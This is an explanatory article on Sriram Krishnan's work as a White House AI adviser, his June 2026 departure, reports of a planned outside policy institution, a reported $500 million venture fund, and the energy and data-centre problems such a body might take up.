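# Sriram Krishnan's planned AI policy institution

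## Who is Sriram Krishnan, and what did he do in the White House?

Sriram Krishnan is an Indian-born American technology executive and investor who advised the White House on artificial intelligence from January 2025 to June 2026. He announced his departure in early June 2026. The technology news site The Next Web reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that he planned to start an outside institution to keep influencing AI policy. The institution has no publicly known name. Krishnan's work in government and the people he worked with there are the best guide to what it might do.

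Washington already has many outside groups that try to shape policy. Think tanks are research organisations, usually non-profits, that study public policy and publish recommendations but cannot enact them. Pro-innovation groups argue for faster AI development and lighter regulation. Some are think tanks, while others mainly lobby or campaign. They chose the "pro-innovation" label themselves, and critics dispute it because it makes anyone who wants stricter rules sound opposed to innovation.

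### Career and appointment

Krishnan studied information technology in Chennai and began his career at Microsoft. *How SRM graduate Sriram Krishnan ended up at the White House* (ThePrint, 2026) dates both his degree and his move to the United States to 2005. *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (Axios) puts the move in 2007, on an L-1 visa. Companies use that visa to transfer staff from offices abroad, so he may well have worked for Microsoft in India after graduating and before moving. He became a US citizen in 2016.

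He spent just over six years with Microsoft in Seattle, mostly on its cloud-computing service, Azure. He then held senior product jobs at Facebook, Snap, Yahoo and Twitter. According to his speaker biography at the Milken Institute, a think tank that runs large conferences, he helped shape Facebook's Audience Network, an advertising business, and Twitter's home timeline. He and his wife, the entrepreneur Aarthi Ramamurthy, hosted a talk show on the audio app Clubhouse that later became a podcast. Its guests included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

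In 2021 (late 2020, according to Axios), Krishnan became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capital firms. General partners run a venture firm's funds and choose its investments. When Musk bought Twitter in 2022, partly with money from Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan helped out at the company alongside David Sacks, another venture investor. The following year he moved to London to open Andreessen Horowitz's first office outside the United States, where he invested mainly in cryptocurrency start-ups. He announced in November 2024 that he would leave the firm, and the London office closed soon afterwards.

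On 22 December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, named Krishnan senior policy adviser for AI at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science. Northeast Herald's *US President-elect Donald Trump appoints Chennai-born entrepreneur Sriram Krishnan as AI advisor* reproduced Trump's statement that Krishnan would work closely with Sacks to "help shape and coordinate A.I. policy across Government". Krishnan later said that Sacks had recruited him.

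Parts of the American right immediately attacked the appointment. Krishnan had argued for raising the country caps on green cards, which limit how many people from any one country can get permanent residence. Axios reported that the backlash on social media quickly turned openly racist. Some users claimed that he had spoken out on H-1B visas, the temporary permits for skilled workers, though he had made no specific comment on them. His job did not formally involve immigration, although AI companies hire many skilled foreigners. The appointment went ahead, but some conservatives still associated him with the quarrel eighteen months later, when *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* (Brady, 2026) recalled it in the magazine The American Conservative. If Krishnan's institution looks for allies across the Republican party, it will probably meet the same suspicion.

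### An adviser without powers of his own

Krishnan shared the AI portfolio with two men senior to him. Michael Kratsios directed OSTP, where Krishnan's post sat, and was responsible for all science and technology policy. Sacks was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and the press called him the "AI czar". He worked part-time as a special government employee, who may serve no more than 130 days a year. His venture firm said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under that limit, according to a September 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), which questioned how he was counting the days. Because coordinating policy across departments is daily work, a good deal of it probably fell to Krishnan while Sacks was away.

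No statute gave Krishnan's post any authority. He could not issue a regulation, sue a state, withhold a grant or sign an agreement for a department. The clearest example is the order against state AI laws that Trump signed on 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It does not mention Krishnan's post. The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to list the laws that the administration considered onerous, and it assigned tasks to the heads of the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission. Nearly all these officials had to consult the holder of Sacks's post, and Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a bill for Congress together.

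An adviser in that position can draft documents, brief decision-makers, carry messages between departments and companies, and speak for the administration in public. All of this depends on access, which Krishnan had early. *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year* (Campbell, 2025) reports that in Trump's first week back in office, before Krishnan had his government badge, the White House called him in to brief senior officials on DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose new model seemed to rival American ones at far lower cost. For the previous year he had been telling colleagues and podcast listeners that the United States had to build faster than China, and the news strengthened that case with the people he was now advising.

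### What he worked on

The best-known document of his time in office is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's AI strategy. ThePrint calls Krishnan a co-author, and the Milken Institute biography calls him a "key architect". Dean Ball, who helped write the plan at OSTP, names its official authors in Hyperdimensional's *America’s AI Action Plan* as Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was acting as national security adviser. Both accounts can be true, since staff usually write what their seniors sign. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) also lists Krishnan among the drafters. It was published by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks movement between industry and government and is critical of him. Krishnan certainly worked on the plan, but how much of the text is his remains uncertain, because conference biographies and hostile profiles both tend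 to exaggerate their subjects' importance.

Abroad, he was a regular member of American delegations:

- In February 2025 he went to the AI summit in Paris. The delegation included nobody from the AI Safety Institute, the government's own model-testing body.
- He took part in AI diplomacy in the Middle East. In September 2025 Broadband Breakfast, in *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), reported him praising a pact with the United Arab Emirates under which partners in the region would build data centres and buy American-made chips.
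- The same month he attended the signing of a technology deal with the United Kingdom, where American firms pledged investments of more than $40 billion. By December Washington had told London that it was pausing its commitments, in a dispute over trade barriers.
- In 2026 he attended India's AI Impact Summit.

His message on these trips was that other countries should adopt the American AI stack, meaning US-made chips, cloud services, models and software.

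The longest domestic fight was over preemption, in which federal law or action overrides state law, in this case state laws on AI. Supporters say that companies cannot easily follow fifty different sets of rules, and that start-ups suffer most. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, but it is less clear how much a president can do by order. Shatorah Roberson, a lawyer at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, told Bedayn of the Associated Press that Trump clearly had no authority to preempt state laws this way. Trump's December 2025 order reflects this difficulty, relying on planned lawsuits and financial pressure. States with laws on the Commerce Department's list would lose some federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

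Krishnan stood in the Oval Office when Trump signed the order, and afterwards said it would protect AI companies from "onerous state laws". But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) gives Sacks the leading role, and describes the order as the result of months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, where Krishnan had been a partner a year earlier. This overlap explains why critics closely watch his next employer and funders, though it does not show that he acted on the firm's behalf.

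The order also called for a proposal to Congress, and in March 2026 the White House published one, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Revolving Door Project again counts Krishnan among the drafters. The framework's seven parts cover subjects including child protection, copyright and workforce training, and the last deals with preemption. In that part, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when others use their models to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, and would still decide where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI. The White House also wanted no new federal regulator for AI. Only Congress could give these recommendations force. Sacks gave up the czar's job within a week of publication, Reuters reported.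 That left Krishnan the more prominent of the two in day-to-day work.

On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, announced early-access agreements that would let it test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, which describes the terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see the models' full capabilities. Experts from other agencies may join the evaluations, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in August 2024, before the Trump administration took office,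 and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the new government's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology.

The Next Web wrote that Krishnan "helped broker" the May agreements, and ThePrint wrote that he helped secure them. Neither outlet gives a source. NIST's announcement mentions Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick but not Krishnan. Krishnan has friends throughout Silicon Valley and could plausibly have helped the talks along, but the Commerce Department made the agreements.

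### The turn towards testing in spring 2026

The May agreements came at an awkward time for an administration that had promised to stay out of the industry's way. In April, Anthropic had unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, and officials in Washington increasingly cited it when they warned about the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about Mythos's effect on the financial sector. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who had not usually dealt with AI, was receptive to his concerns, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

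Trump planned to sign an order on the subject on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks, who had by then left the czar's job, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, which directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", outside organisations that the developer and the government select together. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

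All of this is voluntary. The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance, according to the text quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Even so, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach. The Next Web seems to have confused the order with the May agreements when it gave those agreements a 30-day review window, which does not appear in NIST's announcement. The May agreements bind three named companies to work with CAISI, whereas the June order is an offer to every frontier developer.

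Krishnan's part in the June order is unclear. He announced his departure four days after the signing, and The Next Web's article on his departure mentioned the order but did not credit him with it. He was still in office the following week when Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios thought the controls amounted to a licensing regime and might eventually extend to other companies. The dispute led to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models being taken down.

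By then AI policy was passing to people who ran departments or had influence with the president. Axios named Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles, as well as Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, the White House office for economic policy. Baasch had worked with Sacks and Krishnan to win support in Congress for preemption and was said to be continuing their work in the White House.

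## What did Krishnan say he would do, and what did others report?

Nearly everything known about the planned institution comes from three accounts published on Saturday 6 June 2026. Leo Schwartz of The Information, a technology business site, published an exclusive on Krishnan's departure, the Washington Post ran its own report, and Krishnan announced the news himself on X. The accounts differ on what he would do next, and later articles often failed to distinguish them.

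The press seems to have reported Krishnan's departure before he announced it. Shah (2026), in *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position, the Information reports*, relayed Schwartz's story for the news agency Reuters at 12:40 pm and could not immediately verify it. About three hours later, Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) quoted Krishnan's post. He may have published the post sooner than he intended, which would help explain why he disclosed so little.

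### Krishnan's own words

*White House AI Adviser Krishnan to Step Down* (2026), a story by the Indian news agency ANI, has the fullest text of the post. Krishnan began by announcing that he would leave at the end of the month and, after a break, help tackle "some of the large challenges facing America on AI (more on that later)". He then thanked Trump and Sacks, listed four achievements, and turned to the future under the question "So what's next?"

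Krishnan wrote that there were many tough issues to work through, including energy, data centres and "a clear path for Americans to experience the benefits of AI". He then announced a plan for "building institutions that help tackle some of those challenges for America and its allies", which prompted all the later speculation.

Krishnan wrote "institutions", in the plural, which could mean think tanks, university centres, companies or investment firms. The venture fund of about $500 million that he was reportedly raising by October would arguably fit his sentence as well as a policy group would. He named no think tank, legal form, donor, colleague or opening date, and he did not write that the institutions would try to influence policy. Two of his three examples, energy and data centres, are largely about building things, though both depend heavily on permits and other government decisions.

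The phrase "more on that later" probably misled some readers, because it could refer to a future announcement or to a passage further down the same post. Bloomberg's *Top White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to step down from post* (2026) quoted the opening, including that phrase, but left out the later passage on institutions. Someone who read only that story could have thought Krishnan had given no hint of his plans.

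Krishnan was no more specific seven weeks later, when he recorded an interview on 28 July for Law, disrupted, a podcast hosted by the lawyer John Quinn. He confirmed that he had left the White House a little less than a month before. Asked what came next, he said he wanted to continue the work he had done in government, because the next 18 months to two years would be critical. He mentioned data centres again and added onshoring (bringing production back to the United States). He did not mention an institution in that answer, and said he was going to be "mysterious and vague". Quinn said that they had talked and that he knew some of what Krishnan had in mind. Krishnan was apparently sharing ideas in private, but the exchange does not show whether they included a policy group.

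### What unnamed people told reporters

The phrase "outside institution" comes from the Washington Post article *Top Trump AI/Data Center adviser to leave the White House* (2026). Citing "a person familiar with his plans", Zakrzewski reported that Krishnan had told administration officials he was leaving "to start an outside institution that will influence technology policy". This is the reporter's wording of what one unnamed person said about Krishnan's conversations with others, so it is at least two steps from Krishnan himself. According to *Sriram Krishnan Departs the White House* (2026), an article summarising the Post's report in the Indian American magazine American Kahani, the same person expected Krishnan to keep an active role in the administration's approach to AI.

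The Information's version was more tentative about the plan but gave more detail about the staff. According to Shah, Krishnan had "discussed" starting a policy institution, staffed with engineers, to support the administration's AI plans. Shah attributed the news of his departure to people familiar with the matter, but did not say who, or how many people, had described the institution.

Both newsrooms had heard about a policy institution by the same day, which makes the plan more credible than either report alone would, unless the same person spoke to both. They differed on how far Krishnan had got. One reported that he had told colleagues he was leaving to start it, which suggests a decision, while the other reported only that he had discussed the idea, which he might still drop. They also described the purpose differently. Supporting the administration's plans would tie the institution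 to one government, but an institution meant to influence technology policy could outlast that government or disagree with it.

The detail about engineers is plausible because Krishnan spent most of his career building software products and the government was losing technical staff. Axios reported in June that Thomas Lind, the head of policy for the National Cyber Director, also planned to leave, further reducing the administration's technical expertise. An outside group of engineers could help fill that gap. But none of this is evidence that Krishnan hired anyone or did more than talk about the idea.

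By early June, Krishnan had probably told people in Washington that he wanted to set up some kind of policy organisation.

### What the White House and Sacks said

White House spokesman Kush Desai gave the only official response. He praised Krishnan as "a critical asset" and said the White House looked forward to working with him "in his new venture", a line that ANI took from the Washington Post. Desai evidently knew that Krishnan had something in mind, but "venture" is as vague as "institutions" and need not mean venture capital.

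Sacks said in a social media post, which Bloomberg reported, that Krishnan would continue to work with the White House as an outside adviser. Bloomberg still called Sacks the AI and crypto czar, but he had left that job in March and moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He no longer ran AI policy, but he was a close ally with good access. Krishnan also said he had worked most closely with Sacks, so Sacks was in a good position to know his plans.

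Desai's remark and the Post's unnamed source both support what Sacks said, so continued contact is the best-supported claim about what Krishnan would do after leaving government. None of the three specified a title, term or duties for the role. The legal meaning of "outside adviser" is a separate question.

### How the claims changed in repetition

Some later coverage made these statements sound firmer than they were. The Next Web opened its story by stating without qualification that Krishnan planned to start an outside institution to continue influencing AI policy, but further down it said only that he was "reportedly" starting one. It also attributed to Krishnan a statement by Sacks that Krishnan would remain an outside adviser. In *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*, the payments news site PYMNTS dropped the word "outside" and reported that he planned "to remain on as an adviser",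 which sounds as though he was keeping a government job.

The Next Web's claim that he "helped broker" the May testing agreements may likewise overstate earlier reporting, since Bloomberg had called him only "part of the team" behind them.

Raw Story's *White House official heads for exit* cited "insiders" where the Post had cited one person familiar with the plans. Its headline also placed the departure after a remark by Trump that people did not know who Krishnan was. Trump made that remark at a holiday party in December 2025, six months earlier, and the article gives no evidence that it affected the resignation. American Kahani quotes Trump as saying that same month that "things on AI would not function well" without Krishnan.

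American Kahani wrongly called Krishnan's post brief and said he had offered no further explanation. The text in ANI runs to several hundred words and includes the passage on institutions. American Kahani correctly said, however, that nobody had publicly described what the institution would look like. Mullick (2026), in *Sriram Krishnan's next move fuels AI speculation*, was also more careful. He wrote in mid-June that Krishnan was reportedly "exploring" an institution and had yet to disclose his plans, and he mentioned a return to venture investing as another possibility.

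Everhem's *Why Sriram Krishnan Leaving the White House Matters for the AI Race* (2026), a web article, goes furthest, describing Krishnan as already leaving his office for "a new, independent tech institute". Neither original report called the institution independent, and The Information's report that it would support the administration's plans suggests close to the opposite.

The table traces each claim back to the earliest source for it.

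| Claim | Source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnan would leave at the end of June | His post; he confirmed in July that he had left | Certain |
| He planned on "building institutions" | His post, in ANI | Certain as a statement of intent, but he gave no form, funder or date |
| He would start an outside institution to influence technology policy | One unnamed person, in Zakrzewski | Fairly good, since The Information separately reported a similar idea |
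| Engineers would staff it and support the administration's AI plans | The Information, in Shah | Weak: he had only "discussed" it, and Reuters could not verify the report |
| He would stay on as an outside adviser | Sacks, in Bloomberg | Good on continued contact, but nobody gave terms |
| The institution would be independent | Everhem | Unsupported |

### Why he left

Reuters noted that Krishnan gave no reason for leaving. The closest thing to an explanation comes from an unnamed source, who told the Washington Post that Krishnan was leaving to start the institution, though that may only be the reason he gave his colleagues.

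Other outlets reported the resignation alongside other AI policy news. Reuters mentioned that Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies, and PYMNTS noted that the announcement came days after the 2 June order on access to new models. Neither claimed a causal link. Everhem went further, writing that the departure exposed "a deepening ideological rift" in Washington over national security, energy and corporate power.

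Some circumstantial evidence supports the idea that the turn towards testing models pushed Krishnan out. He belonged to the administration's light-touch camp, according to a Financial Times interview of 3 July summarised in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*. Sacks, his closest colleague, had opposed the draft order in May. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Sacks had told Trump that voluntary vetting would act as a de facto licensing regime and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Krishnan also left the May agreements and the June order out of the list of achievements in his farewell post. That might be because he introduced the list as accomplishments "from last year", but he also included India's AI summit, which was held in 2026.

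The timing counts against the theory. Trump cut back the June order in the direction Sacks wanted before signing it. Lutnick's export controls on Anthropic, a much harsher step, came the week after Krishnan announced his exit, so they cannot have prompted it. On 18 June, Axios treated his departure as one reason influence over AI policy was shifting to other officials, and did not suggest that the shift had driven him out. In his post, Krishnan thanked Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles, the officials gaining that influence, but this is weak evidence of harmony because people also thank rivals when they leave a job.

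Krishnan showed no sign of a quarrel in his later interviews either. He told the Financial Times that there would "not be an FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before they go on sale. Yet the government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest Mythos model and had paused the launch of an OpenAI model. When Quinn asked on *Law, disrupted* whether the administration had reversed itself, Krishnan disputed the description. He said the government could oppose red tape and still want to protect power plants and banks from a model with advanced hacking abilities. He called asking a few leading companies for an early look at such models "a perfectly reasonable thing to do".

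Krishnan may well sincerely believe this. But he also said he talked to his friends in the administration all the time, and a former official who hoped to continue advising it would have good reason to keep any disagreement private.

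## Has the institution been founded?

The institution has apparently not been founded. News and web searches up to 6 December 2026, five months after Krishnan left the White House, found no policy body of his with a name, website, staff or launch date. The searches did not cover company, tax or securities registers, so he could have registered an organisation without announcing it. His only new project to be reported is a venture fund, and that report also relies on unnamed sources.

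Press coverage of Krishnan over the summer added little to the June reports. In July ThePrint repeated that he intended to build institutions, without naming any. 凤凰网科技's *特朗普前AI顾问：总统反对严厉监管 不会设立专门审批机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of his 3 July Financial Times interview, describes it as his first in-depth interview with the paper since leaving government. Neither that summary nor the one by PYMNTS mentions a new organisation, but both are short and deal mostly with licensing.

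The profile of Krishnan that the Revolving Door Project published on 31 August is better evidence. The watchdog examined his past employers, his old firm's lobbying and his foreign trips. It would surely have attacked a new policy group with industry donors if it had known of one. It had only Sacks's statement about Krishnan's plans, which was that he would remain an outside adviser. Krishnan's personal website does not help, because the copy from October 2025 still introduces him as a White House adviser.

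Five months is a short time to set up a think tank, and Krishnan had said he would take a break first. The lack of news suggests only that he had nothing ready to announce.

### The venture fund

More definite news came in October, in The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*. Three people familiar with the matter told the site that Krishnan was raising an AI-focused fund, with a target of around $500 million, to invest in growth- and later-stage companies. Growth-stage companies already have customers and need money to expand, while later-stage ones are often nearing a sale or a stock-market listing. Neither this story nor later coverage gives the amount investors have promised.

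On 8 October, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 published a longer account, *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026). It credits a Chinese market-news feed, but it opens with the same facts and twice refers to other reporting by The Information, so it is very probably a translation of the same story. Most of the extra details come from one or two unnamed people, and no other outlet seems to have confirmed them.

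| Detail in 金融界 | People cited |
|---|---|
| A target of about $500 million, for growth- and later-stage AI companies | Three |
| Krishnan had considered starting his own fund before he joined the administration | Three |
| No date yet for a launch or a first close | Two |
| Possible investors include university endowments and other institutions | Two |
| Krishnan would be the only general partner | One |
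| Investing would begin before the end of 2026 | One |
| The fund would probably hire people with both policy and Silicon Valley experience | One |
| A focus on American companies, with priority for national security and cybersecurity | Unclear, perhaps the person who said he would be the only general partner |

A "first close" is the point at which a fund signs up its first group of investors and can normally start spending their money. Two people said there was no date for one, though one of them also expected investments before the end of the year. Both can be true, but the timetable was already tight in October, and less time remains now. No announcement of a close or a first investment had appeared by 6 December.

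The fund would reportedly use Krishnan's policy background to find companies that could work closely with the government, as many aerospace companies do with NASA. One person in talks to invest told the reporters that Krishnan's experience as an operator, investor and policymaker would be very valuable to companies facing complicated regulation, and that many institutional investors were asking about him. A prospective investor is hardly neutral, but the remarks suggest that Krishnan may be offering investors his knowledge of Washington as well as his ability to pick companies.

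The Chinese text states that Krishnan left the White House because the light-touch approach to AI had run into trouble after Anthropic released Mythos, but it cites nobody for this. The causal link may be a translation error, since an English phrase such as "his departure came as" could easily have become "his departure stemmed from."

### Could he raise $500 million?

The target is high for a first fund. Chemistry, which three partners from well-known venture firms founded in 2024, raised $350 million for its first fund and reached $500 million only with its second (Garfinkle, 2026, *Chemistry raises $500 million second fund to back physical AI*). Theory Ventures, founded by a former managing director of the venture firm Redpoint, raised $450 million for its second fund (Garfinkle, 2024, *Tomasz Tunguz’s Theory Ventures has raised a $450 million second fund*). Casey Caruso, a sole general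 partner as Krishnan would be, raised $75 million for a new fund from backers including Marc Andreessen (Hinchliffe, 2024, *This 31-year-old Google alum raised $75 million for a frontier tech fund*).

These comparisons make Krishnan's target look somewhat more extravagant than it is, because a fund for mature companies has to make larger investments. Chemistry backs companies from their earliest stages, investing $5 million to $30 million at a time. One of its founders called $500 million a "Goldilocks-size fund" for that kind of investing, HedgeCo Insights reported in *Chemistry, the Two-Year-Old Early-Stage Firm* (2026). A fund of $500 million is small among those that buy into mature companies. Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism fund, which invests in national security, AI, energy and defence, has $1.776 billion, a number chosen for its patriotic associations, according to Semafor's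 *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind*. Andreessen Horowitz is Krishnan's old firm, and he could end up bidding against it.

One way around this is co-investment, in which a fund's limited partners, the investors who supply most of its money, also invest directly in the same companies. That would let Krishnan take part in larger deals, but 金融界 reported that it was unclear whether he would offer it.

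HedgeCo Insights describes a market in which established firms, and people leaving famous ones, raise money quickly while many new managers struggle. Krishnan belongs partly to both groups. He spent about four years at Andreessen Horowitz, but he worked there mainly on consumer, social and cryptocurrency start-ups, so he has less of a record in the mature AI companies he would now be buying into. He may well raise the $500 million, but it is not assured.

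### How a fund differs from a policy body

A venture fund exists to make money for its investors, the limited partners. They commit money to the fund, and its manager, the general partner, buys stakes in private companies and tries to sell them at a profit, usually over about ten years. The manager typically charges about 2% of the fund a year and keeps about 20% of the profits. Krishnan's terms are not public, but at those rates the manager of a $500 million fund would receive about $10 million a year to run the firm, plus $100 million of the $500 million profit if the fund doubled its investors' money.

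Most policy bodies are non-profits, which have no owners to take profits and spend gifts and grants on a stated mission. Donors get no financial return. They can stop giving, which may make an organisation careful not to offend them, but they cannot demand their money back if its reports fail to change a law.

This difference would matter if Krishnan's opinions ever conflicted with his investments. He opposes compulsory licensing of AI models, but a cybersecurity company in his fund might earn more if the government required extensive testing. If he ran a think tank, he could argue against such a requirement without hurting its finances, unless his donors objected. As a general partner, he would have a duty to look after the interests of his investors, such as a university endowment that gave him money to earn a return.

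The two also influence policy in different ways. Policy bodies publish research, draft model laws, brief officials and supply witnesses for hearings. They can also train people who later take government jobs. A fund mostly affects policy through the companies it backs, and a fund of this size would probably have little control over them. If it split $500 million equally among 20 companies, each would get $25 million, which buys 0.5% of a company worth $5 billion. An investor with a stake that small rarely sets a company's position on legislation. Krishnan's influence would come mainly from his contacts and public standing, which he would have without the fund.

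Venture firms can still be powerful in politics. The Revolving Door Project found that Andreessen Horowitz spent $100,000 in 2024 lobbying Congress on technology, cryptocurrency and energy. Its two founders each gave $15 million of their own money, split between a group supporting Trump and one supporting the cryptocurrency industry. A new firm with one partner could not soon match that, but it could use its fees to hire a few policy specialists, who might do some of the work Krishnan had in mind for an institution.

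### Did the fund take the institution's place?

Krishnan may have dropped the policy institution in favour of the fund. If so, anyone with policy experience whom he hires will work for the fund. Events so far fit this account, as does the one person's prediction about hiring. 金融界's version of the October story does not mention a policy institution, although The Information had reported the idea only four months earlier and its reporters had good reason to ask about it. This omission is weak evidence at most, because the Chinese editors may have cut a line on the subject.

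But the fund does not look like a fallback for a failed policy project, because three people said that Krishnan had considered starting his own fund before he went into government. The timing is consistent with that, since Axios reported at the time that he announced he was leaving Andreessen Horowitz before Trump offered him a job. The press then linked his exit to possible work with Musk, so he may have had other plans too. If the three people are right, he has returned to an old idea, much as Sacks returned to his own venture firm.

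The fund and the institution may also be separate projects, with the institution further behind. In that case, the institution would need its own money and staff, and almost certainly someone else to run it day to day. Investors in a fund with one general partner depend heavily on that person. Their contracts often include a "key person" clause, which lets them halt new investments if the manager leaves or stops giving the fund enough time. Krishnan could chair a think tank under such a clause, but he would struggle to build one while also raising $500 million. Nothing rules out separate projects, but the only evidence for them is what people told reporters in June, before anyone had reported on the fund.

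Finally, the fund may itself be one of the "institutions" that Krishnan promised in his farewell post. He used the plural, so a fund could be among them, and the energy and data-centre projects he mentioned need a lot of private money. If this is what he meant, he will probably present the fund as a national project when he launches it. Its reported aim of strengthening America's technological lead fits this reading, but many investors describe their work in similar terms, as the American Dynamism fund shows. The Chinese article calls the fund a new *jigou* (机构), which can mean "institution" but is also an ordinary word for a firm, so the term doesn't show what Krishnan's associates called it.

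This explanation fits Krishnan's post better than it fits the June reporting. The Information and the Washington Post described something then that does not sound like a fund for mature AI companies. Unless the sources badly misunderstood him, Krishnan was talking about a policy body in June, whatever else he had in mind. He could call the fund an institution whether or not a policy body follows it, so his use of that word doesn't settle the question.

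His reticence is weak evidence for the fund. American securities rules generally stop managers from publicly advertising a private fund while they raise money, unless they accept extra checks on who invests. If Krishnan was already talking to investors in July, he had a legal reason to be "mysterious and vague" on *Law, disrupted*. Think tanks face no such restriction and usually seek publicity early because it helps them find donors and staff.

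Most likely, the fund is now Krishnan's main project and he has shelved or postponed the policy institution. He may sincerely regard the fund as part of what he promised in June. A named director, a first grant or a job advertisement for the institution would be good reason to reconsider. The fund's launch is consistent with all three explanations, so it would not be a good reason on its own.

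## What would the institution work for?

Krishnan has published no agenda for the planned institution, so any account of its work is inference. The best clues are the three problems he named in his farewell post (energy, data centres and "a clear path for Americans to experience the benefits of AI") and the positions he took in office. Both are imperfect guides, because the list takes up only half a sentence and, as an adviser, he was defending an administration's policy as well as his own views.

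### Energy

AI data centres use a great deal of electricity, and their owners want it sooner than power companies can usually build plants and lines. The strain is easiest to see in PJM, the largest American grid operator, which covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, home to the country's biggest cluster of data centres. *Planning*, a chapter of PJM's 2025 annual report, projects that data centres will add up to about 30 gigawatts (GW) of demand between 2025 and 2030. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. PJM's record summer peak, set in 2006, is 165 GW, so data centres could add as much as 18% to it.

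Customers are already paying for this growth. PJM holds capacity auctions, which pay power plants for promising to be available in a future year. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. A month later, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reported that total wholesale costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion so far that year. The 9% in that headline and the "nearly half" can both be right, because capacity is only one part of the wholesale bill and extra demand in an auction can raise the price that every customer pays. Opponents of data centres will quote the larger share, while the industry will quote the smaller one.

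Blackouts are also a risk. In *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*, DiGangi (2026) described a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year. Grid planners normally aim for no more than one such day in ten years.

Nobody knows how much of the forecast demand will appear. Developers may ask several utilities to supply the same project, and PJM acknowledges that it has to guard against counting such requests twice. Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of planned data-centre capacity to come online (Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*). In November, the market monitor and state advocates for electricity customers urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They warned that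 customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

New supply is also held up, but no longer mainly by the queue for permission to connect. *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026) reports that more than 55 GW of generation had cleared the queue and another 220 GW had just entered review. Thomas leads a trade group for PJM's power producers, who want long-term contracts from data centres and more transmission lines before they build. Canary Media, in *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*, also doubts that all the approved projects will go ahead, and reports that they include more than 50 GW of solar, wind and batteries.

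The AI Action Plan starts with the existing grid. According to AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the government should stop power plants from closing early, get more out of existing lines, and find ways for large customers to manage their use when supplies are tight. For new supply, the plan favours "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn on when they need them, and names advanced geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion. This preference fits PJM poorly, because solar, wind and batteries make up most of what developers could build there soon. An institution that followed the plan closely might promote the power sources that take longest to arrive.

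If Krishnan did hire engineers, they could match requests across utilities to find the duplicates, or measure how far data centres can cut their consumption during peak hours. But better analysis might not settle the argument, because much of it is about who pays. When PJM spent three months in 2025 asking its members how to connect large new customers, they produced 12 proposals, and none won a supermajority.

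### Data centres

Local opposition has become a serious obstacle to data centre construction. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, reported in *Q1 2026* (2026) that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. That roughly equalled the total for all of 2025. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing one. By then, 833 opposition groups were active in 49 states, according to *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026).

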